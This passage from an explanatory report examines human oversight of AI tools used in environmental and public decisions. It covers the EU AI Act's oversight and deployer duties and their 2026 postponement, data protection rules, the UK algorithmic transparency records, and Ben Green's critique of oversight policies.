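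Environmental permits also appear to be outside the list. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives tools that assess applications for public permits and licenses as examples of "other AI systems", separate from the high-risk ones. It also states that bias in such tools can restrict people's rights. A company or landholder could therefore suffer a serious loss because of an AI system that the Act's main oversight rules do not cover.

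For systems that qualify, Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behavior, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The article does not generally require a person to approve each output, although it requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

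Article 26 separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A public authority must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system, according to the introduction to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Article 15 addresses mistakes that return as training data. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

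The 2026 amendments leave Articles 14, 15 and 26 unchanged but postpone their application. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), high-risk uses listed in Annex III must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Legislators delayed the dates partly because technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

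Organizations that use other AI systems have a much lighter duty. The Act originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but in 2026 the European Union weakened this to a duty to take measures that help staff develop that understanding. An environment agency that uses a species classifier should therefore offer its reviewers some training or guidance, but the Act does not require it to show that they catch mistakes. The Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

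The EU's data protection law may help an individual farmer more. It generally restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The law could cover a refused payment if no official had genuinely considered the case, but it would not help a company, or get a map corrected if the map involved no personal data.

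### What agencies publish about human review

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some of their agencies, to publish records about algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect it. An environmental tool could qualify if it influenced inspections or payments, but one that only sorted photographs for researchers probably would not.

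The form has sections on how the tool fits into a decision, what people decide or review, what training they need, and how to appeal. A landholder could use it to find out whether an official was supposed to look at a satellite result before acting on it. But a description of the review process doesn't show that the review works, because an agency could truthfully write that an officer checks every result even if the officer has two seconds for each and has never rejected one.

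A more useful record would include how many outputs people reviewed, how many they changed, how long they took, and how many errors they caught in a test. It would also include how many appeals led to a correction and whether the agency then changed the model or map. INPE's count of contested polygons and their outcomes is closer to such a record than a general promise of human oversight is.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

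In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green compared the assumptions behind 41 oversight policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The policies rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research suggests that people often can't do so reliably.

Green argues that such a rule can be worse than ineffective. It reassures the public and makes a flawed system easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person may take the blame, while the officials who chose the system and the company that supplied it avoid responsibility.

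An agency could easily create this situation with camera traps. If it made one officer responsible for verifying a million images in a month with 160 working hours, the officer would have to check 6,250 an hour. That is more than six times the highest rate Wildlife Insights estimates for an expert, but the database would still show the officer's name beside each wrong label.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. This would move the main responsibility from the individual reviewer to the institution. But the process would be slow and expensive for a small conservation project, and it seems excessive for a tool that only sorts photographs of deer.

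The main reply is that a named reviewer with enough time and authority is better than none. The Serengeti volunteers and the MapBiomas analysts, for example, greatly improved some results. A farmer who receives a wrong alert also needs to be able to contact someone who can examine the evidence and withdraw the alert.

That reply is convincing only if the reviewer has the time and authority to act. A bank employee provides little protection if they can see that a clearing is an old orchard but cannot release the loan. An agency should therefore specify who corrects the record, who reconsiders the decision and how long each has to respond.

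The correction process should make somebody responsible for repeated errors. A reviewer who corrects the same confusion between two gazelle species every week has done their job. The manager who receives those reports has to decide whether to retrain the model, require expert review for both species, or stop using the model to identify them.
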